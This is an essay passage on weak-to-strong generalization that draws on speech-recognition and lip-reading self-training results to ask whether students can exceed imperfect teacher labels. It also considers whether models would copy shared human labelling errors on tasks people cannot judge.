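Training with CTC-guided labels instead of token-by-token labels greatly reduces errors on AVSpeech but slightly increases them on TED talks. With token-by-token labels only, WER was 2.9% on TED talks and 40.1% on AVSpeech. With CTC-guided labels only, it was 3.2% and 24.2%. Mixing the two kinds of step gave 2.9% and 25.0%, which matches the better result on TED talks and is within 0.8 points of it on AVSpeech.

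The lip-reading student performs far worse than its teacher, so it is not an example of a student exceeding its labels. In the largest version, trained on 656 hours of video with gold transcripts and 2,649 hours without, WER on TED talks is 17.6% from lips alone and 0.8% with sound as well. The experiment still shows that good labels can come from a channel in which the task is easy. Haliassos and colleagues found that extra unlabelled video helped lip-reading more than recognition from sound, and they think label quality may be limiting recognition from sound.

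Cross-modal labels may also be easier to correct than their error rate suggests. In one TED talk, a sound-only model transcribed "They want a treatment" as "It wasn't a treatment". If a noise in the room caused a sound-only teacher to make that mistake, a student given only video of the lips could not detect the noise, so it could not learn to repeat the mistake whenever the noise occurs. The teacher's systematic error would be close to random for the student. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

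### What speech can say about tasks that people cannot judge

Speech experiments have a longer and larger record than the text experiments. Researchers have trained speech recognizers on transcripts made by other recognizers, or by earlier versions of the same one, since the 1990s, and the training sets now run to millions of hours. Many groups have found that the newly trained model, called the student, transcribes new recordings more accurately than the teacher model that made its training transcripts. Several of those students started from random parameters. These results are evidence against the view that a model can never be better than its labels, and differences in scoring are too small to explain them.

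The main argument against applying this result to harder tasks is that most captioners could have transcribed the speech correctly. They made slips, left things out or got the timing wrong, and a transcript with a 20% WER still has most of its words right. People who cannot judge a task would tend to make the same mistakes for the same reasons, and nobody could check their labels the way a transcript can be checked against the audio. Among Burns and colleagues' tasks, PGR was lowest in reward modelling, where the label is a person's judgement of a reply. Burns and colleagues also expect future models to be very good at predicting what people would say, which would make human errors easier to copy than a small model's errors are today.

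The second argument is more convincing for such tasks, and results from speech recognition support it. Whisper learned to add speakers' names because many captioners did, and classroom models learned to skip speech that transcribers had skipped. If models learn transcribers' shared habits even when the right answer is audible and data is plentiful, they should also learn shared habits on tasks that lack both advantages. For tasks that people can't judge, the failures in speech recognition therefore seem a safer guide than the successes.

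Training on cases that people can judge may not solve the problem. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, and the models improved on somewhat harder puzzles but not on the hardest ones.

Lip-reading would allow a closer test. Researchers could have people or a weak lip-reading model label video with the sound removed, then train a stronger pre-trained model on those labels, also without sound. The labellers often couldn't tell whether their answers were right, and their mistakes would cluster on words that look alike when spoken. Researchers could then easily score the stronger model by checking its answers against the original audio.
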